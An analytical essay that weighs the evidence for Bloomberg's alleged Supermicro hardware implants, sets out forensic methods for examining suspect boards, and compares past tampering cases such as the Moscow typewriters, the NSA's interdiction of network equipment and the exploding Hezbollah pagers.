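These flaws don't show that anyone attacked Supermicro's customers. The Hacker News (2025) reports medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, and Ivanov said someone who already had administrative access to the BMC could use the related earlier flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of either 2025 flaw, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025). The flaws also affect newer boards than those in Bloomberg's story. But tampering with the firmware was, if anything, easier in 2015, since the BMC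 Markettos studied seemed to check no signature. The 2025 flaws show that it was still possible after Supermicro had tried to prevent it.

The usual reply, which Markettos also gave, is that an implant survives firmware updates. This would be some advantage against a careful buyer such as Apple, which said it updated its servers before using them. Comparing the flash contents with a good copy would also not reveal the implant.

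The advantage is smaller than it sounds. Malicious firmware can also persist, as the BIOS code in the Pentagon's servers supposedly did, and Hudson agreed with Markettos that a large enough firmware change might disable an implant.

A spy agency won't necessarily choose the cheapest method. The National Security Agency's leaked catalogue of tools offered hardware implants for servers as well as the cheaper firmware ones. The agency fitted such devices to intercepted shipments, though, and Hudson thought interdiction a far better way to plant hardware than tampering in a factory, because the device reaches a single target and its discovery would not reveal who planted it. The availability of firmware attacks is a good reason to consider a factory implant unlikely at the outset, particularly one in thousands of boards, but not to rule it out.

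### How far feasibility moves the odds

The probability that the attack happened is the probability that such an implant could work, multiplied by the probability that someone used one if it could. Hudson's demonstration affects only the first of these. Suppose a reader in 2018 thought there was a 50% chance that the implant could work, and a 4% chance that someone had used one on Supermicro's boards if so. The probability of an attack would then be 2%, or about the 1 to 50 odds used earlier. If Hudson convinces the reader that the implant certainly could work, the probability rises to 4%, or 1 to 24. Better prototypes could not raise it further.

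A reader who was already 95% sure that the implant could work would move only from 3.8% to 4% on whether the attack had happened. Hudson would have built the same device whether or not a Chinese unit had built one before him, so his success doesn't show whether one had. He called the technical details plausible, but when asked whether the attack had happened, he answered with a shrug. Wood was just as sure that it was possible, and wrote that "we do not know".

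## Examining a suspect board

If a suspect board did turn up, examiners would have to find out what is on it without ruining the evidence, so they should start with the steps that leave the board intact. The order below assumes a laboratory with one suspect board, a few reference boards and some help from the manufacturer.

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
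| Seal, log and photograph the board | Added wires, hand soldering, missing labels | Anything inside a part or between layers | None |
| Compare it with reference boards, the parts list and the layout files | Extra, missing or different parts and tracks | A change that the reference shares | None |
| Inspect it optically | Wrong markings, shapes or positions | A malicious part that looks ordinary | None |
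| X-ray it | Buried parts; a chip where a resistor belongs | Different circuitry in a chip of the right shape | Little, though a heavy dose can disturb flash memory |
| Scan it by tomography | Tracks and parts on each inner layer | Fine detail on a full-size board | Often means removing parts or cutting the board |
| Measure its impedance | Parts that load the power supply | Parts that take their power from a data line | None |
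| Read the flash chips | Altered firmware in storage | Data altered in transit | Little with a clip, some risk if the chip comes off |
| Record signals at the BMC's own pins | Differences between what the flash sends and what the BMC receives | A device that stays inactive during the test | Usually means removing and refitting the BMC |
| Open suspect packages and image the silicon | Hidden chips and their circuits | Small changes in chips with very fine features | Destroys the part |
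| Demonstrate the malicious function and have a second laboratory repeat it | Whether the part does harm | A function that nobody triggers | None, if it comes before opening the part |

With only one specimen, the last two steps should change places, because a part that someone has opened may never work again.

FitzPatrick proposed a similar order in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*. He would start with any unexplained extra parts, then examine parts on slow serial connections, then unmarked parts, then larger ones. He estimated that a server board has at least 10 parts with firmware, 100 active logic parts and 1,000 passive ones, such as resistors. He thought a thorough examination had to cover them all and would cost six or perhaps seven figures.

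### Custody and photographs

The chain of custody should begin when someone first suspects the board. The finder records the model, revision and serial number, the server's place in the rack, and the names of everyone present. If the server is still running, cutting the power will erase main memory, which may hold an implant's code, but leaving the server on gives the attacker time to remove traces. The usual compromise is to copy the memory and record the network traffic first, then pull out the power cords, because the BMC keeps running when the server is only switched off.

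The board then goes into a numbered bag that shows if anyone has opened it, and anyone who opens it signs the log. Examiners photograph both sides at high resolution, with a scale and before any cleaning. They also record a hash of every digital file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

Even a perfect log starts only at discovery, so it can show that nobody added the part afterwards, but not that a factory installed it. A repair shop, a reseller or a spy who opened the parcel could have added it earlier. The solder can help distinguish these cases, because a factory oven solders most surface-mounted parts at the same time, and a part fitted later by hand may have a different solder alloy, leftover flux or an odd joint. However, a skilled technician can hide most of these signs, and repairs leave the same marks.

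### Reference boards and design files

Most of the later steps compare the suspect board with reference boards, so a poor reference can spoil the whole examination. Ideally the reference boards come from the same production batch as the suspect, since manufacturers change suppliers and fix faults between batches. But if the factory tampered with the whole batch, those boards will contain the same implant, and the comparison won't reveal it. Examiners therefore need reference boards from several batches, as well as the layout files and parts list.

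The files should come from the designer's archive, in a version that predates the alleged tampering. The factory's copy is unreliable if the allegation is that middlemen persuaded plant managers to change it. Even the archived copy is unreliable if somebody corrupted the original design, as Bloomberg's sources suspected had happened to the BIOS code in the Pentagon's servers.

An owner without a reference can measure each board on delivery and again later. Comparing the two measurements could reveal tampering in the owner's own building. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, explains that this method cannot reveal seeding because the first measurement would already include the implant.

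Reference boards are often hard to get. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022) lists old, customised and poorly documented boards among those for which genuine samples may not exist. The Supermicro boards in Bloomberg's 2018 story are now more than ten years old.

### Light and X-rays

In optical inspection, a person or software compares photographs of the suspect board with photographs of a reference board. Software saves a great deal of work, since one board in Jessurun and colleagues' image collection had about 1,500 surface parts and 4,000 pieces of text. Without a reference, the software has to learn what ordinary boards look like, and there are few examples to learn from. The Jessurun collection covered 93 boards, and the largest earlier public collection covered 165.

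A part's ordinary appearance proves little. According to Securing Hardware's *hardware implants*, FitzPatrick used to show audiences a simple logic chip and a microcontroller that did the same job but also stored the last 1,024 bits it had processed. He also suggested hiding a device inside a capacitor, a metal cylinder that would still look like a capacitor on an X-ray.

The hardware engineer Bunnie Huang used this as an argument against Bloomberg. Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019) reports that he thought it implausible that such cunning attackers would use recognisable implants. His objection has some force, but attackers are sometimes careless, and investigators find the careless work first.

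X-rays, such as those used in factory spot checks, can reveal buried parts and chips disguised as resistors. But Hudson points out in *Modchips of the State* that they would not necessarily distinguish a genuine chip from a counterfeit with a different circuit in the same package.

Tomography combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which examiners can view one layer at a time. Jessurun and colleagues note that parts mounted on a board interfere with the images, so researchers have mostly traced copper on bare boards. An ordinary X-ray of an assembled board can still reveal a chip in the wrong place. Large boards are also hard to scan in detail. If a detector 3,000 pixels wide has to take in a board 30 centimetres across, each pixel covers 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a fine copper track. For more detail, the laboratory must scan small regions or cut the board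 up.

*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reviews these and other ways of imaging boards. One of the more unusual proposals is to watch a running board in infrared for unexpected temperature changes. The paper does not test how many deliberately hidden implants examiners could find with these methods.

Weighing a board is much cheaper, and Wood included it among the random checks a manufacturer could make. But a ceramic part the size of the one Bloomberg pictured would weigh a few milligrams, and the board weighs about a kilogram, so ordinary differences in solder would hide the part.

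### Measuring the power network

Nearly every chip on a board draws power from a shared copper network, and an extra chip slightly changes that network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) used this effect to test boards. With the board switched off, they touched probes to several points on the network and measured the impedance from 300 kHz to 3 GHz. This gives one curve for each point and one for each pair of points, so five points give 15 curves.

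They compared boards by the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, neither ever turning back, it is the shortest leash that will do. The test flags a board whose curves lie too far from those of the reference boards:

```
flag the board if   distance to reference  >  mean + 3 x SD

mean, SD = average and standard deviation of the distances
           between pairs of genuine boards
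```

| Boards | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 genuine and 5 altered Arduino Due boards | Three small malicious circuits on each altered board | All correct |
| 3 genuine and 3 fake Intel network cards | Cheaper parts and circuits | All correct |
| 39 Arduino Uno boards from three makers | Two makers' versions stood in for clones | All correct |
| 7 desktop computer motherboards from two production lines | One transistor | All correct |
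| 5 PYNQ-Z2 development boards | A recycled main chip on two of them | Errors with a single threshold |

The perfect scores come from very few boards. A test that finds only 55% of altered boards would still detect five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55^5). Accuracy also depended on where the probes were placed. On the Arduino Due boards, probing a single point gave between 62% and 91% accuracy, and only combinations of several points gave 100%.

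The motherboard result can also be read as a warning about false alarms. Both production lines were legitimate, and the researchers only treated one as counterfeit. In a real search for implants, the same test would have flagged an approved substitute. The failure with the PYNQ-Z2 boards had a similar cause. Two genuine boards, whose main chips dated from weeks 21 and 33 of 2020, differed more from each other than one of them did from a board with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring several genuine batches and checking which one the suspect board most resembles.

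An attacker could also avoid the power network by powering the device from a data signal. The researchers accept this possibility, though they wrote that nobody had reported such an attack. Hudson's 2018 design gets its power this way. The test would be much better at detecting a six-pin chip with its own power connection, like the one in Bloomberg's pictures.

### Firmware and the signals that reach the BMC

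Examiners should read each flash chip with an external device called a programmer, not through the baseboard management controller (BMC), since a corrupted BMC could return a clean copy. They should then compare the contents with the manufacturer's official firmware release.

The contents of a board's flash chip often differ from the vendor's official download for harmless reasons. River Loop Security (2018), a firm that examined Supermicro hardware after Bloomberg's story, found that settings and blank space accounted for some of the differences. Its staff wrote software that compared the files byte by byte and measured how random each region looked, which helps to separate code from settings and empty memory. A match isn't conclusive either, because the flash and the download would also agree if someone had put malicious code into the official release.

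Nor will reading the flash reveal a device that alters data on the way to the BMC:

```
SPI flash ---- A ---- suspect part ---- B ---- BMC

Programmer on the flash chip       reads at A    original data
Signal recorder on the flash pins  reads at A    original data
Signal recorder on the BMC pins    reads at B    what the BMC receives
```

The flash stores and sends the right data, and the device changes it afterwards. A programmer also reads the chip in a different pattern than a BMC does at startup, so the device may not activate during the read. Replacing the flash with a chip that the owner programmed himself leaves the device in place.

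The only sure place to look is therefore the BMC's pins, because they lie beyond every point on the board where such a device could sit. Hudson warned that probing there is much harder. The pins are tiny balls of solder underneath the chip, so a technician may have to remove the BMC and refit it on an adapter that brings the signals out. An examiner who already suspects a particular resistor can instead probe its far side.

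One recording won't be enough, because Hudson's prototype succeeded only about once in 80 startups. If its failures left no trace, an examiner would need to record about 240 startups for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Each recording also has to cover the whole startup, because some BMCs read their firmware once to check its signature and again to run it. Wood's company has built tools that let the first reading pass and change the second, so an examiner who stopped recording after the signature check would see only unaltered data.

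### Opening the package

To see a chip's circuit, a laboratory dissolves or grinds away the package and photographs the silicon, usually with an electron microscope. If the part is supposed to be a resistor, a quick look may be enough to expose an implant, since a resistor should not contain a processor. It is much harder to show that a genuine-looking BMC has no extra circuit among its many thousands of logic blocks.

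*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) tested how well examiners can detect malicious changes to a chip. According to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2022), a red team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, as stand-ins for malicious circuits. A blue team then had to find every difference between the layout files and electron microscope images of the manufactured chips. Each chip came from a different manufacturing generation, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

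Electronics For You reports that the blue team found every change in the three older generations of chip. The 28-nanometre chip was harder, because a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of logic blocks. The team also flagged about 500 unchanged blocks out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. People can check 500 false alarms by hand, but at the same rate a chip with 500 million blocks would produce about 170,000.

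This is the best measured result for any step in the examination, but the blue team had the layout files. Chip makers guard these files closely, so an outside laboratory would probably have to reconstruct the circuit or compare the suspect chip with a genuine one. Current AI processors also have features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

### Showing what the part does

To show that a strange part is malicious, examiners need to trace its connections, extract its code if they can, and show a harmful effect, such as the BMC running a command that its stored firmware doesn't contain.

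The most convincing test is to move the part. If replacing it with an ordinary resistor stops the effect, and fitting it to a clean reference board reproduces the effect there, the effect is hard to blame on anything else. Zhu and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the suspect transistors between four motherboards and found that the odd measurements moved with the transistors.

A second laboratory should then repeat the work without knowing which board is suspect. If it has to pick the altered board out of ten similar ones, it has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. Two laboratories working independently would both guess correctly only 1% of the time. The first laboratory has to plan for the repeat test from the start, because if it dissolves the only suspect chip, the second can only study photographs of it.

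### Innocent parts that look like implants

Unexpected parts and wires on a server board can have ordinary explanations. Designers leave empty pads to allow for substitute parts or to use the same design in several products, so one board may have a part where another has an empty pad. Factories also correct mistakes with extra wires and hand soldering. FitzPatrick once described running fine wires from an implant so that it would look like "factory rework". An examiner therefore can't dismiss a repair on sight, but should ask the manufacturer for the repair record before suspecting an implant.

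Counterfeits are harder to judge. One company told Hudson that without its own representative in the factory, cheap parts were certain to end up in the machines that assemble its boards. Hudson also showed counterfeit serial interface chips with the same markings as the real ones but completely different circuits. Such a chip fails the comparison with the approved design and could hide a backdoor, but the usual motive is money. FitzPatrick believed that nearly every published picture of a hardware implant really showed a device for getting around anti-counterfeiting checks.

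A package with two pieces of silicon is another common cause of alarm. Often one is a microcontroller and the other is the memory it needs. Network sockets also cause alarm, as in the Raspberry Pi scare. Wood thought the ordinary passive parts inside such sockets were the most likely explanation for Appleboum's Ethernet connector.

River Loop's examination produced the best-documented false alarm in the Supermicro case, an inductor that Sophia D'Antoine found on a test point. The firm had no circuit diagram, so its staff took the equipment apart, studied the tracks with high-resolution scans and electrical probes, and worked out the connections by hand. They looked for parts that joined systems with no reason to be joined, such as an outside serial connection and the storage controller. Hudson reports that D'Antoine also found printed labels that didn't match the parts beside them. It took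 an X-ray to clear the inductor, a passive coil with no circuit that could run code. With a diagram, the team might have settled the question in minutes.

River Loop Security reported finding no suspicious chips. Its examination would very probably have caught a part the size of a rice grain on the board's surface. It is weaker evidence against subtler implants, because the team used X-rays only in some cases, opened no chips and doesn't mention recording signals at the BMC.

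False alarms are common partly because there are so many parts to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board has 1,110 parts and a 2% chance of carrying an implant, and that an inspection catches 90% of implants but also flags 1% of legitimate parts. It would flag about 11 legitimate parts on every board, so any one flagged part would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of being an implant. If X-rays then cleared 99% of the flagged legitimate parts and no implants, a part that still looked suspicious would have about a 14% chance of being an implant, which is enough to justify further examination but not a public allegation.

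### How well researchers have tested these methods

Nobody can yet give a reliable error rate for a whole examination. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers mostly test each detection method on their own examples, so outsiders can't compare the results. They found few physical measurements of realistic attacks and no comprehensive study of how much normal boards vary. They also wrote that nobody had yet shown that an attacker can't make a malicious chip look exactly like a genuine one under a camera or X-ray.

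Harrison and his co-authors favour prevention. They reviewed more than fifty attacks and argued that most would fail against a well-designed system in which chips check signatures and encrypt what they send each other. A BMC in such a system would reject altered firmware wherever the implant sat. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the parent company of Bloomberg News, which ran the implant story, but the paper calls the published details too thin to analyse the alleged implant.

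There is even less evidence for AI servers. The most complex board that Zhu and colleagues tested was the desktop motherboard, which had six layers and hundreds of parts, while boards for AI servers often have 20 layers or more and thousands of parts. The researchers also measured only one of the motherboard's more than 30 separate supply voltages.

The power network test would probably also do worse on them. AI processors can draw around a kilowatt at roughly one volt, so their boards need many capacitors to keep the supply steady, and these can mask an extra chip. In a simulation with a chip hidden among six capacitors, measurements at single points away from the chip were at most 52% accurate, barely better than chance. Measuring between points on either side of the chip worked better, but doubling the number of capacitors made both methods less accurate.

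### What a published finding must contain

Someone who announces an implant should publish enough for a sceptical engineer to check the work and for other owners to search their own boards. FitzPatrick objected to testing servers after Bloomberg's story mainly because nobody had published such identifying details. A finding that a board is clean should meet the same standard where it applies. River Loop's post doesn't, because it gives neither the board model nor the number of boards, and its photographs are stock images.

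A complete finding would contain:

1. The board's model, revision, serial number and production date, and how many boards the laboratory examined.
2. The custody log from discovery onwards, including any gaps.
3. The number, source and batches of the reference boards, and the origin and date of the design files.
4. The part's exact position, with photographs and X-rays of the suspect and reference boards side by side.
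5. A diagram of every connection between the part and the rest of the board.
6. Copies of the firmware with their hashes, and the official release that the examiners compared them with.
7. Signal recordings from both sides of the part, with the number of startups and how many showed a change.
8. Images of the silicon, and any code from the part that the examiners could extract.
9. Instructions for reproducing the malicious effect, its success rate, and the result of moving the part to a clean board.
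10. The innocent explanations that the examiners considered, the evidence against each, and the manufacturer's reply.
11. A list of the steps they skipped, and the known error rates of those they used.
12. A signed report from a second laboratory that handled the specimen itself, including any disagreement with the first.

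## How other disputes over tampered hardware turned out

Some allegations of tampered hardware were proven, while others were discredited or remained unresolved. The table compares six of them with Bloomberg's 2018 report.

| Case | Specimen | Who examined it | Function shown? | How the culprit came to light | Time to public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow, 1984 | 16 machines | The NSA | Yes, in detail | Opportunity, plus clues in the design | 8 months to a press leak, 28 years to the NSA's published history |
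| NSA interdiction of network equipment | None in public | Nobody outside the NSA | Only in the agency's own account | The agency's internal documents | About 4 years |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Thousands | Outside experts reviewed the design and photographs | Yes, when they exploded | Company records, officials, then an admission | Under 2 months |
| BadBIOS, 2013 | One researcher's computers | The researcher; others checked his data | No | Nobody identified one | None |
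| Chinese-made solar inverters, 2025 | About 30 inverters | US national laboratories | No malicious function found | Nobody identified one | None |
| Nvidia's H20 chips, 2025 | Many, in Chinese hands | No published examination | No | The accusation was against the designer | None by the end of 2025 |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 | None in public | Unnamed testers, according to unnamed sources | Described only | Intercepts and informants, according to unnamed sources | None in 8 years |

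### The typewriters in Moscow

The NSA found Soviet bugs in American typewriters because a friendly government had discovered an implant in equipment at its own embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes the case using the agency's own reports and interviews with its staff. The NSA learned of the implant in August 1983. Its analysts examined the device and concluded that only a large, modern industry could have made it. They assumed that more existed and that the United States was a likely target.

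In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan, code-named GUNMAN, to ship the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment home for examination. Staff took in about 10 tons of replacements and brought out 11 tons of equipment. The ambassador told embassy employees that they were getting a communications upgrade, which was true but wasn't the reason for the exchange. The NSA had X-rayed and dismantled each replacement before shipping it, so that it could later compare the machine with its original condition.

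About 25 people searched the old equipment. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the film with images of a known standard. They began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone in a trailer noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits in the keyboard area. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether it was a bug, because some typewriters had memory, which could explain the extra circuits. They were persuaded it was a bug because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

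Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. The NSA then taught other agencies how to inspect machines in the field, and inspectors found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate.

Engineers took a bugged typewriter and a clean one apart side by side to find out what the bug did. A Selectric prints with a ball covered in raised characters, and a set of metal arms moves in a different combination for each character. The Soviets had replaced six arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets' movements, and the circuits turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored eight codes and sent them out in a short radio burst. The engineers also found that the bug could not detect a space or a hyphen, because the ball did not move for either.

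The NSA was not a neutral examiner, because its reputation depended on finding something and the head of its communications security branch had offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. Those incentives could have led the team to mistake an odd part for a bug, but they hardly explain 16 machines with the same hidden bar, the same magnets and working transmitters.

An earlier search had missed the bugs. In 1978 a technician examined embassy typewriters but X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor, because he assumed that any bug would alter the power supply. A report that he had X-rayed the typewriters and found nothing would have been badly misleading. Maneki attributes the miss to the implants running on batteries at the time. The first three did, but by her own dates a mains-powered one was shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so the batteries may not explain every miss.

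### Network equipment opened in transit

The strongest evidence that the NSA tampers with equipment in transit comes from its own staff. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, an internal NSA article from June 2010, describes intercepting shipments, installing "beacon implants" in the devices, repackaging them and sending them on. Its photographs show people carefully opening a box and working at what the caption calls a "load station". Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014.

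The Intercept recounts one operation from the article. The NSA learned that the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment had ordered equipment for its internet backbone, and intercepted the order. Several months after delivery, one of the beacons sent a signal to the agency. The NSA got more than it had expected because the country's mobile phone traffic also crossed the backbone, which let the agency collect records of whom subscribers called, when, and where they were. A 2013 slide describes a similar operation against equipment ordered from a manufacturer in China for a network that carried classified phone calls.

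No outsider has published an examination of one of these beacons. After press reports said that the NSA had altered Cisco's routers, Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products or how the NSA installed the implants, which left worried customers with nothing to search for. The article doesn't make clear whether the beacons were added parts or altered firmware, so on its own it proves interdiction but not hardware implants.

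The article is still convincing evidence of who did it. An insider wrote it for colleagues, not to impress outsiders, and described a particular customer. US prosecutors also charged Snowden with stealing government property, which would make little sense if his documents were forgeries. The article is less reliable about how well the operations worked, since staff newsletters tend to report successes.

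### The pagers and their invented supplier

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Reuters' *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* put the toll at 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded, and later counts are slightly higher.

Reuters obtained photographs of a dismantled battery pack and an account from a Lebanese source who knew the pagers first-hand. A thin sheet holding six grams of the explosive PETN lay between two battery cells. The source said a strip of highly flammable material served as the detonator. It contained no metal, so X-rays did not reveal it. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February and found nothing suspicious.

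Measuring how much energy the battery stored might have been a cheaper and better test. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, so it stored much less energy than a 35-gram pack should. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down quickly, according to the same source, but kept handing out the pagers until hours before the attack.

The attackers had also prepared for a buyer who checked the product's background. The pager, model AR-924, carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company that had licensed its name. Neither the pager nor its battery was on the ordinary market, so someone created web pages, a promotional video and listings in two online battery shops. An anonymous forum user praised the battery's data sheet. A salesperson then kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer agreed.

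Accounts differ on when Hezbollah's pagers were tampered with. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) says Israeli operatives are believed to have intercepted them during distribution. According to L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon*, The New York Times reported that BAC Consulting, a Hungarian company with the Gold Apollo licence, was an Israeli front. The Times also reported that BAC made ordinary pagers for other clients and produced Hezbollah's separately, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli shell company behind explosive pagers used by Hezbollah*. Reuters could not establish where the pagers were made. The front-company account fits better with a custom-made model and battery, and would make the attack a form of seeding.

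If that account is right, comparing a suspect pager with a reference pager would probably have failed, because the attackers had designed the product themselves.

Spy agencies had used fake or friendly suppliers before. The Intercept's documents record that Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to computer components, and that France's service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. The Senegal claim came from a source with only indirect access.

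### BadBIOS and the inverters

In 2013 Dragos Ruiu, a respected Canadian security researcher, said that malicious firmware he called BadBIOS had infected computers in his laboratory. Nobody else had come across it. The Register (2013) reported his claims that it worked on Windows, Mac, Linux and BSD systems, spread by altering the firmware of USB sticks, and stopped machines from booting from a CD. He also believed that infected machines with no network connection were exchanging data through their speakers and microphones.

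Experts thought each of these abilities was possible, but Softpedia's *BadBIOS Malware* objected at the time that Ruiu had presented no concrete evidence. When he later released data from his machines, analysts found only what a healthy computer would contain. That December, other researchers showed that computers could communicate by sound. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* pointed out that their method sends data from a machine that is already infected and does not show how to infect one. The experiment gave Ruiu the same limited support that Hudson's chip gives Bloomberg, by removing one reason to call the story impossible.

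Ruiu was in some ways a better witness than any of Bloomberg's sources, because he gave his name, had the machines in front of him and had the skill to examine them. He still seems to have been mistaken. Someone who searches a modern computer for weeks will find behaviour he can't explain, and if he suspects an almost undetectable infection, he can attribute each new oddity to it. A named expert's account is therefore much weaker evidence until other people have tested the same machines.

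In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid. The report relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. One of them said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The fear was that such a radio could bypass a utility's firewall and let someone switch off many inverters at once.

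Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article on the inverters "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and credible named sources. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that an undocumented function might have no malicious purpose.

Eight months later, pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) described an analysis the department had shared with energy companies. Its laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications did not match their documents, but judged both cases unintentional and not malicious. Manufacturers often document only the functions they have activated, so an inactive radio can be left out without any intent to hide it. Based on this analysis, the reporters' sources were probably right that some inverters had undocumented communications,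 but wrong, or at least premature, about their purpose.

The analysis doesn't prove that Chinese inverters are free of malicious radios. A random sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time if one inverter in ten had one, and about 74% of the time if one in a hundred did. pv magazine's account also doesn't mention any laboratory tests on the batteries.

Governments restricted the equipment anyway. In April 2026 the European Union announced a ban on public funding for projects with Chinese inverters, according to PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters*. In July the US Federal Communications Commission listed foreign-produced inverters as a national security threat, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*. DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The bans can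 still be sensible, because manufacturers can control their inverters remotely through functions they don't hide. But the bans are not evidence that the radios in the 2025 report were malicious.

### China's complaint about Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of back doors in the chip and to provide supporting documents. A back door here means a hidden way for an outsider to control the chip or get data from it.

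The regulator's two reasons were that American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, and that unnamed American experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The proposal shows that some US politicians wanted a tracking function, but if anything it suggests that the chips did not already have one. The experts' claim concerns what Nvidia could do. The regulator published no altered chip, code or test result with the summons.

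Nvidia denied the allegation at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This was a signed, factual denial on a subject that mattered to the company's investors. But Nvidia, like Crypto AG, was the accused designer, so its denial is weaker evidence than one from a supposed victim.

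This allegation would be hard to test by the usual methods. If Nvidia had built in such a function, every H20 would have it, so comparing chips would reveal nothing. The function also would not be a hardware implant, since the designer would have approved it. Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, so there were plenty to examine, but circuits that fine are very hard to check under a microscope. The most convincing proof would be to send a signal to an ordinary H20 and make it shut down or leak data.

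Chinese officials had a motive to publish such a demonstration, so its absence is evidence against the allegation. The evidence is weak, because they might have failed to find the trigger or preferred to keep it for their own use. They also had a commercial motive for the complaint, since they wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and were discouraging them from buying the H20.

Two later developments are relevant to the allegation but don't prove it. In August 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources said that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. A tracker placed in a box or server chassis is a separate device, not a function of Nvidia's chip. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it had built monitoring software that customers could choose to install and that could help show where its chips were. This supports the regulator's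 point that tracking was feasible, but it doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden function. By the end of 2025, neither side had published an examination that settled the question, so the allegation remained unproved.

### What the proved cases share

The three proved cases had two kinds of evidence that the inverter report lacked. Outsiders eventually had either the altered object or a record written by the people who altered it. They also had details that someone else could check, such as the type of typewriter, the label on the battery or the name of the Syrian company.

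All three attacks targeted chosen customers. The Soviets altered typewriters bound for American diplomats, the NSA opened parcels addressed to its targets, and Hezbollah bought a product that somebody had created for it. None resembles the bulk factory tampering that Bloomberg described in 2018. The precedents are therefore a modest reason to start out thinking that tampering with a few boards prepared for one customer is more likely than tampering with thousands. The reason is only modest because three cases are very few, and they exclude any attack that nobody exposed.

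The cases also weaken the argument that owners would quickly have noticed an implant's communications. The typewriter bugs transmitted for about eight years. Their bursts were too short for the inspectors' old equipment to recognise, and they shared a frequency band with Soviet television stations. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off when inspectors were in the building. Apple and Amazon had much better tools for monitoring internet traffic than the embassy had for radio, but a skilled attacker would have known that.

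### Could a find in 2015 have stayed secret?

If the US government obtained altered Supermicro boards around 2015, it has never said so publicly. GUNMAN is the natural precedent, but it is weaker evidence that such a find could stay hidden than its reputation for secrecy suggests, because CBS publicly revealed the bugs on 25 March 1985, eight months after a technician discovered them.

The government had tried hard to prevent the leak. Before the equipment swap, the White House at first allowed the NSA to brief only the secretary of state and the director of the CIA. After the discovery, the NSA briefed its own senior staff one at a time in a soundproof chamber. But it had to warn other agencies and allied governments, and with each warning more people found out. When the story broke, the CIA's director demanded a list of everyone the NSA had briefed, then gave up looking for the source because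 the list was too long.

By Bloomberg's account, the FBI and the Air Force faced the same problem when they warned companies about Supermicro. If so, the leak was the 2018 article, published about three years after the find. CBS also relied on unnamed sources, and it was right that the Soviets had bugged about a dozen typewriters in the embassy. Other journalists then got the mechanism wrong. For example, one expert told Discover magazine that the Soviets were probably timing the sounds of the typing ball. Errors in Bloomberg's technical description therefore don't rule out a real find.

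After GUNMAN, the State Department set up a new security bureau in November 1985, and Congress provided $35 million in 1986 to improve embassy security. After Bloomberg's report, by contrast, senior officials said they had seen no evidence to support it, and federal agencies kept buying Supermicro equipment. A government trying to protect a secret might respond that way, but the US government did not respond that way to GUNMAN.

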